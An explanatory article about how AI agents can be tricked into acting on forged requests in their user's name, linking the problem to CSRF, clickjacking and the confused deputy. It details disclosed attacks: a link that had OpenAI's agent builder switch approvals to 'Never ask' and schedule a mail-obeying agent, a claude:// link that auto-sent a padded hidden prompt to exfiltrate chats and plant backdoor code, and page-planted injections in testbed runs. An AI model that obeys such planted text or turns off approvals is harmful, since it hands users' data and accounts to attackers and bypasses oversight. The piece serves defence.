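# How an AI agent can tell its user's requests from forged ones

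## What does it mean for a request to come from an agent's principal?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. People use agents to answer mail, edit files, fill in web forms and carry out tasks across several services, which requires access to the user's accounts and permissions. Anyone who can make a request look like the user's can use those permissions. A forged request is one that appears to come from the agent's user but does not.

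Websites had this problem before agents did. In cross-site request forgery, one site makes a visitor's browser send an authenticated request to another site. In clickjacking, a person's real click lands on a control that an attacker has hidden or disguised. The risk is greater with agents because a request to an agent is written in ordinary language and can ask for nearly anything the user could do.

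### An email that nobody asked to forward

Suppose that Ana, the office manager of a small firm, uses an AI agent on a website and has connected it to her work mailbox. On a page about a trade fair, she clicks a link labelled "Programme". The link opens the agent's website and carries a stranger's instructions to forward the newest email from the firm's bank to an outside address. The site puts these instructions into a new conversation and submits them as if Ana had typed them. Half a minute later, the agent has forwarded the email, although Ana only clicked a link and never mentioned the email to anyone.

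Ana is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it should follow. An organisation can also be a principal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word for both the businesses that build products on those models and the people who use the products. It distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests Claude should weigh without acting on their behalf. The stranger is a third party, but the agent carried out the request in the stranger's text.

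The website identified Ana through her session. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use, carries almost no information from one request to the next, so at sign-in the server gives the browser a short string, called a cookie, to send back with later requests. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the current draft of the technical standard, explains that the cookie usually holds an identifier, which the server uses to look up what it has stored about the visitor. A session is the series of requests that share this identifier. When Ana clicked, her browser attached the cookie, as it would for any visit, and the server correctly identified her.

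Ana's agent accessed the mailbox through a connector, a link to an outside service that she had authorised once and that the agent could use from then on. To use a connector, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters, and the surrounding software runs it. The agent made one tool call to search the mailbox, then another to forward mail to the stranger's address. The mail service accepted both because they came with the permission Ana had given.

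Browsers divide the web into origins. An origin, as *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines it, is roughly the combination of a page's scheme (http or https), host and port. A script on one origin generally cannot read pages from another, so the trade-fair page could not have read Ana's conversation. Browsers do let one origin send requests to another, and Barth points out that blocking these requests would stop people from following links. The stranger did not need to read anything through the browser, because the agent would send the email out.

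Ana never chose to use her authority to forward that email. Her browser sent the cookie because it does so with ordinary requests to that site, and the mailbox permission was available because the session was hers. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper describes a world with doors but no keys, in which a door opens when the right person walks up to it. Such doors are convenient, but they also open when someone else has tricked the right person into walking up to them.

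Ana's case is invented, but it resembles a real flaw. *AgentForger*, a disclosure from the security vendor Zenity Labs, describes a link that opened OpenAI's tool for building workplace agents and submitted the text it carried, with no action from the user beyond the click. The victim had to be signed in to ChatGPT and have access to the tool. They also had to have authorised at least one connector already, so no new consent screen appeared. Zenity has an interest in making such flaws sound alarming, but by its account OpenAI accepted the report within a day and repaired the tool within four days, in June 2026.

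### The compiler and the billing file

This fault is known as the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and stored them in SYSX, in a file called STAT. To let it write to STAT, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to files in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed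 it because of the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every component had worked as designed. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the licence from Tymshare, and it could not specify which one it was using for which file. It should have used the licence to write the statistics and the customer's own rights to write the debugging output. Instead, it used the licence to open the file the customer had chosen for the debugging output. A confused deputy, in Hardy's sense, is a program that one party leads into misusing another party's authority. Miller and colleagues stress that the mistake was the compiler's use of its access for the wrong purpose, not the access itself.

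Hardy considered the obvious repairs, but none worked. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse BILL, but that was only one of several sensitive files. The output code had been correct when it was written and became wrong when someone granted the licence, so finding the fault meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer the capability, a single credential that both names a file and grants the right to write to it.

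Ana's agent fits this description closely, because it used the authority of her cookie and connector to act on a target named in the stranger's text. Bingler and colleagues find the same split in cookies generally. The web address specifies what to act on and the cookie authorises the act, but an attacker may have chosen the address. The failed repairs would fail here too. An agent that refused to forward mail to outside addresses would be of little use in an office, and protecting only the bank's emails would leave other important emails exposed.

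The agent is in a worse position than the compiler in two ways. First, Hardy's troublemaker could choose only the file name, because the compiler's code fixed what would happen to the file, whereas the stranger wrote a whole instruction and so chose both the action and its object. Second, the harm fell on an individual user. At Tymshare, a customer turned the company's authority against the company, which at least kept the billing file and could check what had happened to it. The stranger used Ana's authority against her and in her name, and the mail service's records would show an email that she had apparently forwarded.

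### Identity, channel and intent

"Did this request come from Ana?" combines three questions that need separate answers. The first is about identity, or whose session this is. The second is about the channel, the route by which the words got into the conversation, such as key presses in the input box, a link, another program or a scheduled job. The third is about intent, or whether Ana meant this action, with these details.

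In Ana's case, the server correctly identified her. A stricter sign-in would have changed nothing, since she would have passed it. The request's channel was a link that somebody else had written, but the site recorded the text as something Ana had typed, so the agent had no record of where it really came from. Ana intended to look at a trade-fair programme. She clicked the link deliberately, but a click alone doesn't show what a person wanted.

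Software can easily treat the first answer as if it were the third. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, a study of agents that operate web browsers, observes that services with a consent page have treated a valid session as evidence that the account holder chose the details of the request. Cross-site request forgery had already shown that this inference was never quite safe, and it fails again when an agent works inside the session.

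A request can also come through the user's channel without expressing the user's intent. *PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026), a disclosure from the security vendor Oasis, compares two attacks on Anthropic's Claude. In the earlier one, a link loaded a prompt with hidden instructions into a chat, and the victim still had to press send. The user did submit that prompt, but without intending the hidden instructions. In the later one, against the desktop application, clicking the link was enough, and the agent acted on the prompt without any evidence that a person had written it or chosen to submit it. Anthropic's fix keeps the prompt in the input box until the user sends it. Whether sending it expresses her intent then depends on how much of the text she can see and whether she reads it.

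A request can also match the user's intent when someone else wrote it. If a colleague sends Ana a link that opens her agent with a request to summarise the minutes of a meeting, and she wants that summary, a rule that rejected every request from a link would reject one she wants carried out. Establishing who is making a request can also be difficult. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that run inside the messaging service Slack generally rely on shared connections, or on ones that the agent's builder set up, because Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person who calls on the agent. The person making the request may therefore be using someone else's access.

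Intent is the one of the three that matters to Ana, but no field in a web request contains it. A system has to infer her intent from the channel, ask her, or have her state it beforehand in a form a machine can check.

### Stolen accounts and planted instructions

A thief who takes over Ana's account causes a different failure, because the server mistakes the thief for Ana. Bingler and colleagues describe an attacker on the network who intercepts an unprotected session cookie, replays it to a webmail server and reads the victim's mail. Encrypting the connection or cancelling the session helps against this attack. Neither would have caught the forged request, because the stranger never held Ana's cookie and her own browser attached it to the request.

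An attacker who steals a user's credentials has traditionally had a large advantage over one who forges the user's requests, because the thief can see the replies. A web page can make a visitor's browser send a request to another site, but it generally can't read the response, so the forger is limited to effects such as changing a setting. An agent with a mail connector removes much of that limit, because the forged request can tell the agent to email the results to the attacker.

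Indirect prompt injection is closer to forgery, and people confuse the two more often. The user gives the agent a genuine task, but content the agent reads while doing it contains harmful instructions. Hossen tested this in June 2026 by asking agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that the work could not proceed until someone cleared an access review, which was in fact a third party's request for access to the account. Without a defence, the agents approved the request in all 53 runs. In a second scenario, the page supplied an address to receive the account's billing events, and they registered it in all 20 runs. When a harmless note replaced the planted one, none of 92 runs sent a request to approve or register anything, which establishes that the planted note caused the approvals.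 The count does not measure how often such attacks succeed in real use, because Hossen used a testbed and a single note in each scenario.

Developers have rules for which instructions a model should follow, even if models apply them unevenly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, classes documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note that the email contains them but not simply carry them out. OpenAI likewise gives each instruction an authority level under rules that rank OpenAI, developers and users. It reports that training models to rank instructions by trust makes them more robust to injections in tool outputs.

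All of this assumes that the system has labelled the text correctly, but a forged request arrives with the user's label. Anthropic advises caution about text in the user's turn that supposedly comes from Anthropic or a business customer, and recommends giving it no more trust than a user would get. That is still enough trust to have an email forwarded. A model that followed the principle perfectly would still have done what the stranger wanted, unless it detected something odd in the wording.

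Attacks that combine a forged request with injection are harder to classify. A link might carry a bland request to open a page and follow the setup notes there, with the harmful instructions injected through those notes. A filter that checked the link's text would have little reason to block it, and a defence against injection would wrongly treat opening the page and following its notes as Ana's request. It makes sense to classify such cases by how the task began. If the principal never set the task, the request is forged, whatever the agent reads afterwards.

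In the flaw that Zenity Labs reported, the forged request in the link instructed OpenAI's tool to build a new agent, switch off its approval prompts and run it every few minutes. On each run, the new agent searched the victim's mailbox for messages from the attacker and did what they asked. An agent should treat email as information, but this one was configured to obey the attacker's messages as orders. Fixing the link flaw prevents attackers from creating more agents this way, but it doesn't stop an agent that is already running, because that agent no longer needs the link.

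## How did websites learn to reject forged requests and hijacked clicks?

Websites had to deal with forged requests long before AI agents did. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) reports that cross-site request forgery was among the twenty most exploited security vulnerabilities of 2007. Browser makers and site developers have since built several defences, most of which check what page a request came from. Clickjacking gets past those checks because the request comes from the right page, so it needed separate defences.

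### A forged bank transfer

Suppose Ana also pays her firm's suppliers through its bank's website. She signs in, and the bank's server gives her browser a session cookie. She enters a recipient and an amount in the form on the transfer page and submits it. The browser sends a POST request, the kind of HTTP request that normally submits data, with both values in its body and the cookie attached. The server matches the cookie to her session and moves the money.

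An hour later, Ana is still signed in when she opens a stranger's page in another tab. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a guide from a reference site for web developers, describes what can happen next. The stranger's page contains a form addressed to the bank, with hidden fields that name the attacker as recipient and set the amount. A script submits the form as soon as the page loads. Unless the bank has restricted the cookie, Ana's browser attaches it, and the server receives a request with the same address, fields and valid cookie as her earlier one. The bank pays the attacker, although Ana clicked nothing.

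The forged request looks genuine because it carries the user's cookie. Browsers attach cookies based on a request's destination and, by default, largely ignore which page caused it. According to MDN, an attacker needs a site that changes something in response to a request, relies only on cookies to check who sent it, and uses other parameters the attacker can predict. If the bank accepted transfers by GET, the kind of request that fetches pages and pictures, the attacker would not need a form. An image tag containing the transfer's address would be enough, since the browser would send the request while trying to load the picture. Barth and colleagues note that anyone who can post an image on a forum could then carry out the attack.

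Gmail had a cross-site request forgery (CSRF) flaw in late 2007. The paper says an attacker used it to add a filter that forwarded all of one man's email, then used those messages to help take over his web domain. A footnote adds that he later repudiated the incident, so the account may not be accurate about what happened to him, but it still illustrates what the flaw allowed.

Browsers could have prevented these attacks by never attaching cookies to requests from other sites. *Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Valsorda, 2025), an open-source maintainer's comparison of the available defences, explains that browsers allow cross-site requests to carry cookies mainly because they always have. Changing that would break existing sites, notably those that use single sign-on, in which an account on one site signs a person in to another.

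### Secret tokens

The most popular defence in 2008 was a secret token. When the bank's server builds the transfer page, it puts an unpredictable token in a hidden field of the form. The browser sends the token back with the recipient and amount, and the server refuses the transfer if the token is missing or wrong. The stranger can copy the rest of the form but cannot guess the token, and the browser stops a script on the stranger's page from reading it from the bank's page. A correct token therefore shows that whoever composed the request had access to a page the bank had served to Ana.

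The token must be tied to Ana's session. Otherwise an attacker could open an account at the same bank, get a valid token there and put it in the forged form. Barth and colleagues compare several ways to tie a token to a session. A site can use the session identifier itself as the token, but then anyone to whom Ana sends a copy of the page can take over her session. It can keep a table that matches tokens to sessions, but the table may grow large. They recommend having the server compute the token as HMAC(*k*, *s*), which needs no table. Here *s* is the session identifier, *k* is a key known only to the site's servers, and HMAC is a function whose output nobody can produce without the key. Any of the servers can repeat the calculation to check a token, and someone who learns the token cannot work back to the session identifier.

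Developers often made mistakes when adding tokens. NoForge, a tool that automatically added them to existing sites, put them on every link in a page, including links to other websites, which then received the user's token. It also missed forms that scripts created in the browser. As Valsorda puts it, tokens turn a forgery problem into a leak problem, because an attacker who can read a token can forge requests again.

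Many sites that protected everything else left the sign-in form unprotected, where no session yet exists to tie a token to. This allowed an attack that Barth and colleagues named login CSRF, in which the attacker's page signs the victim's browser in to an honest site under the attacker's account. The server then treats the victim's requests as the attacker's, though nobody has stolen a password. In their PayPal example, a dishonest merchant does this to a customer halfway through a purchase, and she adds her credit card to the merchant's account, believing it is her own.

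Tokens barely affect users when they work, but they burden developers, who must add them to every form that changes something. In *Automatic CSRF protection based on Fetch Metadata headers*, Lock describes the burden in ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's web framework. A site that runs on several servers has to share encryption keys among them securely. Opening a second tab can also invalidate the token in the first, so the site may reject a form the user had started there.

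### Headers that name the source

A server can instead check where a request came from. Browsers have long sent a header called Referer (a misspelling that stuck) with the address of the page that caused the request. If the bank receives a transfer request whose Referer contains the address of the stranger's page, it can refuse. But the header is sometimes missing. A lenient site accepts requests without it, but attackers can make a browser leave the header out. Facebook's login form was lenient, and Barth and colleagues describe how an attacker could get past its check by sending the request from a type of address for which browsers sent no Referer. A strict site refuses all requests without the header, including those from honest users.

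To find out how many users that would be, the researchers spent $100 on advertisements on each of two networks in April 2008. The advertisements appeared 283,945 times, and each time the viewer's browser sent a series of requests to their laboratory's servers. The Referer header was missing or wrong for roughly 3 to 11 per cent of users over unencrypted HTTP, but for only 0.05 to 0.22 per cent over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection.

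The gap between the two suggested that equipment in the network, such as company proxies, was removing the header, since it can edit unencrypted traffic but usually not encrypted traffic. In many cases where the header was missing, the browser also still made the referring address available to scripts. The header was probably removed for privacy, because a full Referer can disclose what a person searched for or the name of a page on a company's internal network, and the header was missing more often on requests between different sites. The paper recommended strict checking for sites that used only HTTPS, and for login forms in particular. On an ordinary unencrypted site of the time, strict checking would have turned away too many visitors.

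The researchers also proposed a replacement called the Origin header, which browsers have since adopted. It contains only the origin of the page that caused the request and omits the parts of the address that revealed private information. When a browser cannot provide the origin or withholds it, it sends "null", so servers can distinguish these requests from those of old browsers that never sent the header. For Ana's bank, the header would show that the forged transfer came from the stranger's origin.

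The Origin header can be hard to check because a server can't always determine its own origin. Valsorda points out that many servers sit behind a proxy that changes the host name they receive, so somebody has to configure the right one. Legitimate requests can also arrive marked "null", for instance after a redirect through another origin, and the server has to treat them as foreign. Some privacy extensions remove the header, which he considers a security flaw in the extension because it can leave the server with no reliable sign that the request crossed origins.

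Another option, for sites that send all their changes by script, is to require a custom header on those requests. Browsers let a page's script add such a header to requests to its own origin, but block a request with one to another origin unless that origin has agreed to it. Ordinary HTML forms cannot add headers, so a request with the header did not come from a form on another site. The site's own HTML forms can't add the header either, so they no longer work for anything important.

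### Cookies that stay at home

A site can set the SameSite attribute when it issues a cookie, to control whether the browser sends that cookie with requests that other sites cause. With the value Strict, the browser withholds the cookie from all of these requests. With Lax, it sends the cookie only if the request moves the whole tab to a new page and uses a method that should not change anything, such as GET. With None, it sends the cookie with all of them. Either Strict or Lax would have stopped the stranger's POST form, because the transfer request would have reached the bank without the cookie that identified the user.

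Strict can also get in the way of legitimate visits. Bingler and colleagues give the example of an employee who clicks an emailed link to a confidential project page. The browser withholds the cookie because the link came from the webmail site, so the employee gets a "page not found" error despite being allowed to see the page. Refreshing doesn't help, because the browser deliberately treats a reload like the original request. Otherwise, a frustrated user could complete an attack by reloading the page. The draft standard suggests issuing two cookies, a permissive one for reading and a strict one for making changes, so that a visitor who follows a link can see the page but must sign in again before changing anything.

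Lax avoids most of this trouble but protects less. Some frameworks can treat a GET request as a POST, which makes forgery possible again. SameSite also counts all the subdomains of a registered domain as one site, so an attacker who controls a neglected marketing page on one of them can send requests that carry the main application's cookies. Embedded widgets and some forms of single sign-on need their cookies sent across sites, so they have to opt out with None.

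These costs have kept browsers from imposing the protection on every site, so a site that wants it has to set it itself. Chrome began treating cookies as Lax when a site had not chosen a value. Mozilla opened a task to do the same in Firefox, *[meta] Enable sameSite=lax by default*, and later closed it as WONTFIX. Valsorda judges that the general rollout mostly failed because it broke too many sites, especially their sign-on, and that the weaker defaults now in use do not stop CSRF.

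### Fetch Metadata

Browsers now also describe each request in headers known as Fetch Metadata. A page's script can't set or change these headers because their names begin with "Sec-". The most relevant one here, Sec-Fetch-Site, gives the relationship between the page that caused a request and the server receiving it. W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025), a working draft from the body that standardises much of the web, defines four values for this header.

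| Value of Sec-Fetch-Site | Source of the request | Example at Ana's bank |
|---|---|---|
| same-origin | A page with the same scheme, host and port | Ana submits the bank's own transfer form |
| same-site | A different origin within the same site | She follows a link from the bank's help pages on another subdomain |
| cross-site | A different site | The stranger's page submits its form |
| none | No website, only the browser's own controls | She types the bank's address or opens a bookmark |

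Redirecting a request through a trusted site does not remove the "cross-site" label. If a request goes from the bank to another site and back again, it still carries that label when it returns. The browser sends a second header, Sec-Fetch-User, only when a user's action, such as a click, caused a move to a new page. Its only value is "?1", meaning true.

All the major browsers have supported these headers since Safari added them in March 2023, according to Web Platform DX's *Fetch metadata request headers*. Valsorda used them to design a procedure that is now in the Go programming language's standard library. The server first accepts requests that should not change anything, such as GET requests, and requests from origins the developer has listed as trusted. It accepts any other request if Sec-Fetch-Site is "same-origin" or "none" and rejects it if the header has a different value. If the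 header is missing, the server compares Origin with its own host name. If both headers are missing, it accepts the request, on the reasoning that no modern browser sent it and so no browser was tricked into sending it.

This method takes developers much less work than tokens do. Lock found nearly the same procedure in a preview of Microsoft's .NET 11. The method still needs exceptions for legitimate requests from other sites, such as a shop that posts an order to a separate payment domain. Browsers send the headers only to HTTPS addresses and to the user's own machine, so older unencrypted sites have to use the Origin header instead.

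The procedure would not have protected Ana when she clicked the "Programme" link. Her click produced a GET request that moved her tab to the agent's website. Browsers send Lax cookies with such requests, and the sample policy in MDN's *Fetch metadata* allows the requests so that links from other sites keep working. This exemption is safe only if a GET request just displays a page, and a site that starts an agent in response to one breaks that convention. The server could still have checked the headers, and OpenAI has since used one of them, Sec-Fetch-Site, in a fix for ChatGPT. The headers would have correctly read "cross-site" and "?1", but neither value would have shown what Ana wanted.

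Even "none" is weaker evidence than it looks. W3C reasons that servers can trust such requests because they "somehow represent a user's direct intent", but concedes that the category is poorly defined. Pasting a stranger's shortened link into the address bar also produces "none", and its draft recommends keeping that value when the link redirects to its real destination.

### The click on a hidden button

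In clickjacking, the attacker tricks the user into sending the request from the real site's own page. Suppose the stranger's page contains a frame, a region that displays another page, and loads the bank's real transfer page in it with the stranger's details already filled in. The stranger makes the frame completely transparent and places it over a button that offers a free prize. When Ana clicks on the prize, the browser delivers her click to the bank's invisible "Transfer" button.

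A CSRF token does not help, because the bank's form already contains a valid token and submits it as usual. The Origin header contains the bank's address and Sec-Fetch-Site is "same-origin", because the bank's own page sent the request. SameSite cookies give some protection. The browser withholds Strict and Lax cookies from a page framed by another site, so the bank's page would load as if Ana had not signed in. Widgets that need users to be signed in when embedded on other sites cannot use this protection.

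*Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) sorts the attacks into three groups. The first hides or disguises the target, meaning what the victim is actually clicking on. An attacker can make the target transparent, cover a payment's amount and recipient while leaving the "Pay" button visible, or crop everything except the button. The second group hides the real pointer and draws a fake one elsewhere on the screen, or moves the keyboard's focus to another field while the victim types. The third exploits timing by waiting until the victim has decided to click, then swapping the target in faster than a person can react. The attacks that had spread widely by 2012 were fairly petty, tricking people into pressing Facebook's Like button or reposting a link on Twitter, but researchers had shown that the same methods could turn on a webcam or approve access to private data.

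The standard defence is to forbid framing. A site sends the X-Frame-Options header, or the newer frame-ancestors rule, which can list the origins allowed to frame a page, and the browser refuses to display the page in any frame the site hasn't allowed. Before these existed, sites used scripts that tried to break out of frames, but attackers could often disable them. Adoption was slow, and *On the Fragility and Limitations of Current Browser-Provided Clickjacking Protection Schemes* (2012) found that about 15 per cent of the websites it analysed protected themselves against clickjacking. A bank can ban framing with almost no drawback, but a ban is unusable for a Like button or a payment widget, which exists to appear on other people's pages. Facebook would have had to list much of the web as permitted.

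### How often people fall for it

Huang and colleagues tested three attacks on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They analysed 2,064 participants, each of whom faced one version of one attack, with or without a defence. The buttons were harmless copies of real ones.

In the webcam experiment, a loud video advertisement played beside a "skip this ad" link. The page hid the real pointer and drew a false one, so participants who moved the false pointer to the link and clicked were actually clicking "Allow" on a webcam permission box. Of 72 people, 31 granted access, compared with 4 of 68 in a control group that saw the same box without the trick. The true danger may be greater, because about half of the control group never tried to skip the advertisement, and the trick cannot work on people who sit through it.

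Another attack asked people to double-click a button. After the first click, the page opened a pop-up window under the pointer, showing a request for access to the person's Google account, and the second click landed on "Allow Access". The attack succeeded with 43 of 90 people. Google had blocked other sites from framing its page, but this didn't stop the attack because a pop-up is a separate window. For many of the others, the attack failed only because the pop-up loaded too slowly.

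The highest success rate came from a game in which players clicked on buttons as fast as they could for a chance at $100. A Like button eventually appeared under the real pointer while the player watched a false one, and 83 of 84 people clicked it. But the researchers also ran the game without clickjacking, showing the Like button as the next target, and again 83 of 84 people clicked it. The paper's headline figure of 98 per cent is therefore better evidence of how quickly people stop reading buttons than of how well clickjacking works.

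The researchers proposed a browser defence called InContext, in which a site marks its sensitive buttons. Before delivering a click to one of them, the browser compares a picture of that part of the screen with a picture of the button drawn alone, and cancels the click if they differ. The browser also freezes the surrounding page when the real pointer comes near the button, to counter false pointers. To counter attacks that rely on timing, it ignores clicks on a button that has just appeared under the pointer until the user moves the pointer out and back in.

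Freezing the page within 20 pixels of the webcam box cut successful webcam attacks to 3 of 72, and requiring the pointer to leave and return cut successful double-click attacks to 0 of 88. The results for the game were harder to judge. With a combination of defences that included a half-second wait after the pointer arrived, only 3 of 73 players clicked the Like button on the pointer's first pass over it, compared with 78 of 84 without any defence. Yet 45 of the 73 eventually clicked it, many after hovering over it for a while, because InContext could make players notice the button but couldn't make them care whether they clicked it.

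The picture check added at most about 31 milliseconds to a click in the prototype, which few people would notice, but other defences were more disruptive. Delays before a button responds had already annoyed users of browsers that tried them, and dimming the rest of the screen was jarring and did not measurably improve the results. The prototype did not include the pointer defences, which the researchers only simulated for the study. W3C later drafted its own browser protections for embedded widgets, but *Clickjacking Revisited* described five attacks on human perception that bypassed them completely, with success rates from 20 to 99 per cent. Most of the remedies it considered either reduced usability too much or failed to protect users.

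### Real clicks and fake ones

Browsers also try to establish whether a person made any gesture. Under the HTML standard, a click, tap or key press gives a page a short-lived status called user activation. For a few seconds, the page may do things that browsers otherwise block as a nuisance or a risk, such as opening a pop-up or filling the screen. Sites that want to start a video with sound also have to wait for the visitor to do something first.

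Websites can also check individual events. The browser gives each click event a property called isTrusted, which is true when a person clicks and false when a script on the page generates the click. A developer can therefore make a sensitive button ignore scripted clicks, though this may break testing tools and browser extensions that have legitimate reasons to use them. The check doesn't stop automation software that controls the browser from outside the page, which can produce events marked as trusted. It doesn't stop clickjacking either, because a real person makes the click.

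DoubleClickjacking, which the security researcher Paulos Yibelo described in late 2024, passes all of these tests. The attacker's page opens a second window on top of itself and asks the visitor to double-click there. Meanwhile, the page underneath loads a genuine consent screen, such as one that asks whether an application may access an account. The first click closes the top window, and the second lands on the consent button below. The consent screen fills its own window instead of a frame, so framing restrictions do not apply and Lax cookies arrive as usual. The form contains the right token, and the browser marks the click as trusted. Huang's participants had faced the same double-click attack twelve years earlier, except that the windows were in a different order. Yibelo's suggested remedy, which resembles one from Huang's study, is to keep the sensitive button disabled until the visitor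 moves the mouse or presses a key. Each site has to add this to its own pages, and visitors who arrive ready to click have to wait.

Web defences assume that a genuine gesture on a genuine page reflects the user's intent. This is usually reasonable for a bank transfer, because the bank's page displays the recipient and amount, and a person who sees them and presses "Transfer" probably means it. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the assumption fails. If an attacker surrounds an undisguised Like button with pictures from a charity, a visitor may click it deliberately while misunderstanding what she is endorsing, and no browser check will detect the mistake. An agent weakens the link between gesture and intent even further. As Hossen observes, an agent working in the user's session loads the service's real form and submits it, so a token that ties the request to that form cannot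 distinguish the agent's request from the user's.

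## How can a link give an agent orders in its user's name?

A web address can carry text as well as a location. The part after the question mark holds named values called parameters. Search engines have long put the words of a search in a parameter usually named q, and most large AI assistants copied the convention. A link to an assistant's website can hold a whole prompt in its q parameter, and clicking the link opens a new conversation with that prompt in it. The "Programme" link that Ana clicked was one of these, which programmers call deep links because they open an application in a given state.

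### Why assistants accept prompts from links

Deep links are useful when whoever writes the link knows better what to ask than whoever clicks it. Anthropic gives examples in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. A step in an outage procedure can open the right code with a diagnostic question ready. A monitoring alert can link to an investigation of the metric that triggered it, and a link in a failed-test notice can fill in the name of the job. Publishers use the same mechanism for buttons that ask an assistant to summarise an article.

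Assistants handle the prompt in a link in one of two ways. With pre-filling, the application places the prompt in the input box and waits for the user to send it. With auto-submission, the application sends the prompt without any further act by the user. Auto-submission can therefore break the web's convention that following a link changes nothing, which pre-filling preserves.

Auto-submission probably seemed natural because search engines do it. A link to a search runs the search at once, which is harmless because the search changes nothing and only the person who clicked sees the results. *Reprompt* (2026), a disclosure about Microsoft's Copilot by the data-security vendor Varonis, says that running the prompt immediately makes the assistant quicker to use and supports automation. The risk was small when assistants could only answer questions, but it grew when companies connected them to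 mailboxes and let them fetch web pages. Hardy's compiler had likewise been safe until staff gave it more authority.

Products still differ in what they let a link do. Craft documents a setting that lets a link send its prompt immediately in the company's agent application. Fabric Agents accepts a similar setting in its web interface, but asks the user to confirm before it creates the session or sends anything. The programming tool Qoder first shows the user the text and, once she confirms, puts it in the input box without sending it.

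### A link that built an agent

AgentForger, the flaw that Zenity Labs reported to OpenAI in June 2026, involved auto-submission in a tool for making other agents. Normally, an employee using the tool can stop at each step. She opens the builder in ChatGPT, picks a template and describes what the agent should do. She then reviews the configuration, connects services, decides which actions will need her approval, tests the agent and publishes it.

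Zenity Labs found that the builder's URL accepted one parameter that selected a template and another that held instructions for the builder. The researchers chose the "Chief of Staff" template. When a victim clicked the link, the page submitted the instructions as soon as it loaded, and the builder worked through them as a list of tasks.

It created an agent named "TASK Mail Operator" and attached services that the victim had already connected to ChatGPT, including Outlook, Gmail, Slack and Teams. The researchers had told it to leave out any others, to avoid a consent screen.

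By default, OpenAI requires a person to approve actions that write or send something, but an agent's author can change this. Mistaking the link's instructions for the author's, the builder then switched Outlook's approval setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask". It published the agent with hourly schedules staggered five minutes apart, so that the agent ran every five minutes.

Finally, the builder opened Preview Mode, which ran the new agent on the victim's real accounts with the approval settings that the builder had just changed. The agent therefore started working before its first scheduled run.

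From then on, the attacker could send the agent jobs by email. In a follow-up, Zenity Labs had the agent map an organisation's staff and projects from its mail, chats and calendars. The agent also sent back a table of passwords it had found in Slack messages, and posted a link to a fake login page in Teams under the victim's name. Colleagues who might have distrusted a stranger's email would have seen a request from someone they worked with. These were the vendor's own demonstrations, and it reported no real victims.

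Zenity Labs traces the attack to two root causes. The builder executed text from a link without protection against cross-site request forgery, an old web flaw, and it allowed that text to change security settings, including approvals and schedules. Letting a prompt change the approval settings removed the one control that could still have caught the forged request. If turning off approvals had required a click on a settings page, the forged agent might still have read the victim's mail, but it would have had to ask her before sending any of it out.

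OpenAI fixed the flaw by removing the parameter that held the instructions, according to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), which disclosed the flaw on 23 July. This closes one route into the builder, but Zenity describes no change to what a prompt can do inside it. So instructions that arrive another way, such as in a document the user pastes in, might still be able to switch approvals off.

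### A link that sent its own prompt

PromptFiction, which Luz disclosed in July 2026, affected Claude Desktop, a program that runs on the user's own computer. On installation, it registers with the operating system as the program that opens addresses beginning with claude://, much as a mail program does for addresses beginning with mailto. Clicking a claude:// address in a web page, document or chat message starts the application and passes it whatever the address contains.

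Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* explains that the desktop application accepted a prompt in a link's q parameter, as Anthropic's website did. The website put the text in the input box and waited for the user to send it, but the desktop application sent it automatically. None of the website defences could stop this, because the operating system passes the address directly to the application, not as a web request with an Origin or Sec-Fetch-Site header to check.

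The prompt appeared in the conversation after the application sent it, so an attentive user might have noticed it. The researchers hid most of it by making it long, because Claude Desktop shows only the opening lines of a long message and puts the rest behind a "show more" control. Their prompt began with a cheerful request for a picture made of typed characters, followed by enough padding to push the instructions that mattered out of view.

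Even on a plain installation with no outside services connected, those instructions could send the user's earlier conversations to the attacker. Claude can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that may contact only a few approved servers. One of these servers belonged to Anthropic and offered file storage to any developer with an account. The hidden text told Claude to find a sensitive conversation, save it as a file and upload it to the attacker's storage.

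The attack could go further if the user had added Anthropic's Filesystem Server, an extension that lets Claude read and write files on the computer. Depending on how it was configured, the application might ask permission for each write, and a user who had asked only for a picture would probably refuse. So the hidden text told Claude to do nothing yet, but to add a few lines to every program it wrote for the rest of the session. It described the lines as a debugging aid that the user had already agreed to.

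Later, the user in the demonstration asked for a script to check a news feed. Claude asked permission to write the file, as it was meant to, and she sensibly agreed because she had requested the script. But the file also contained the extra lines that the attacker had ordered. When she ran the script, those lines connected her computer to the attacker's and let the attacker run code on it.

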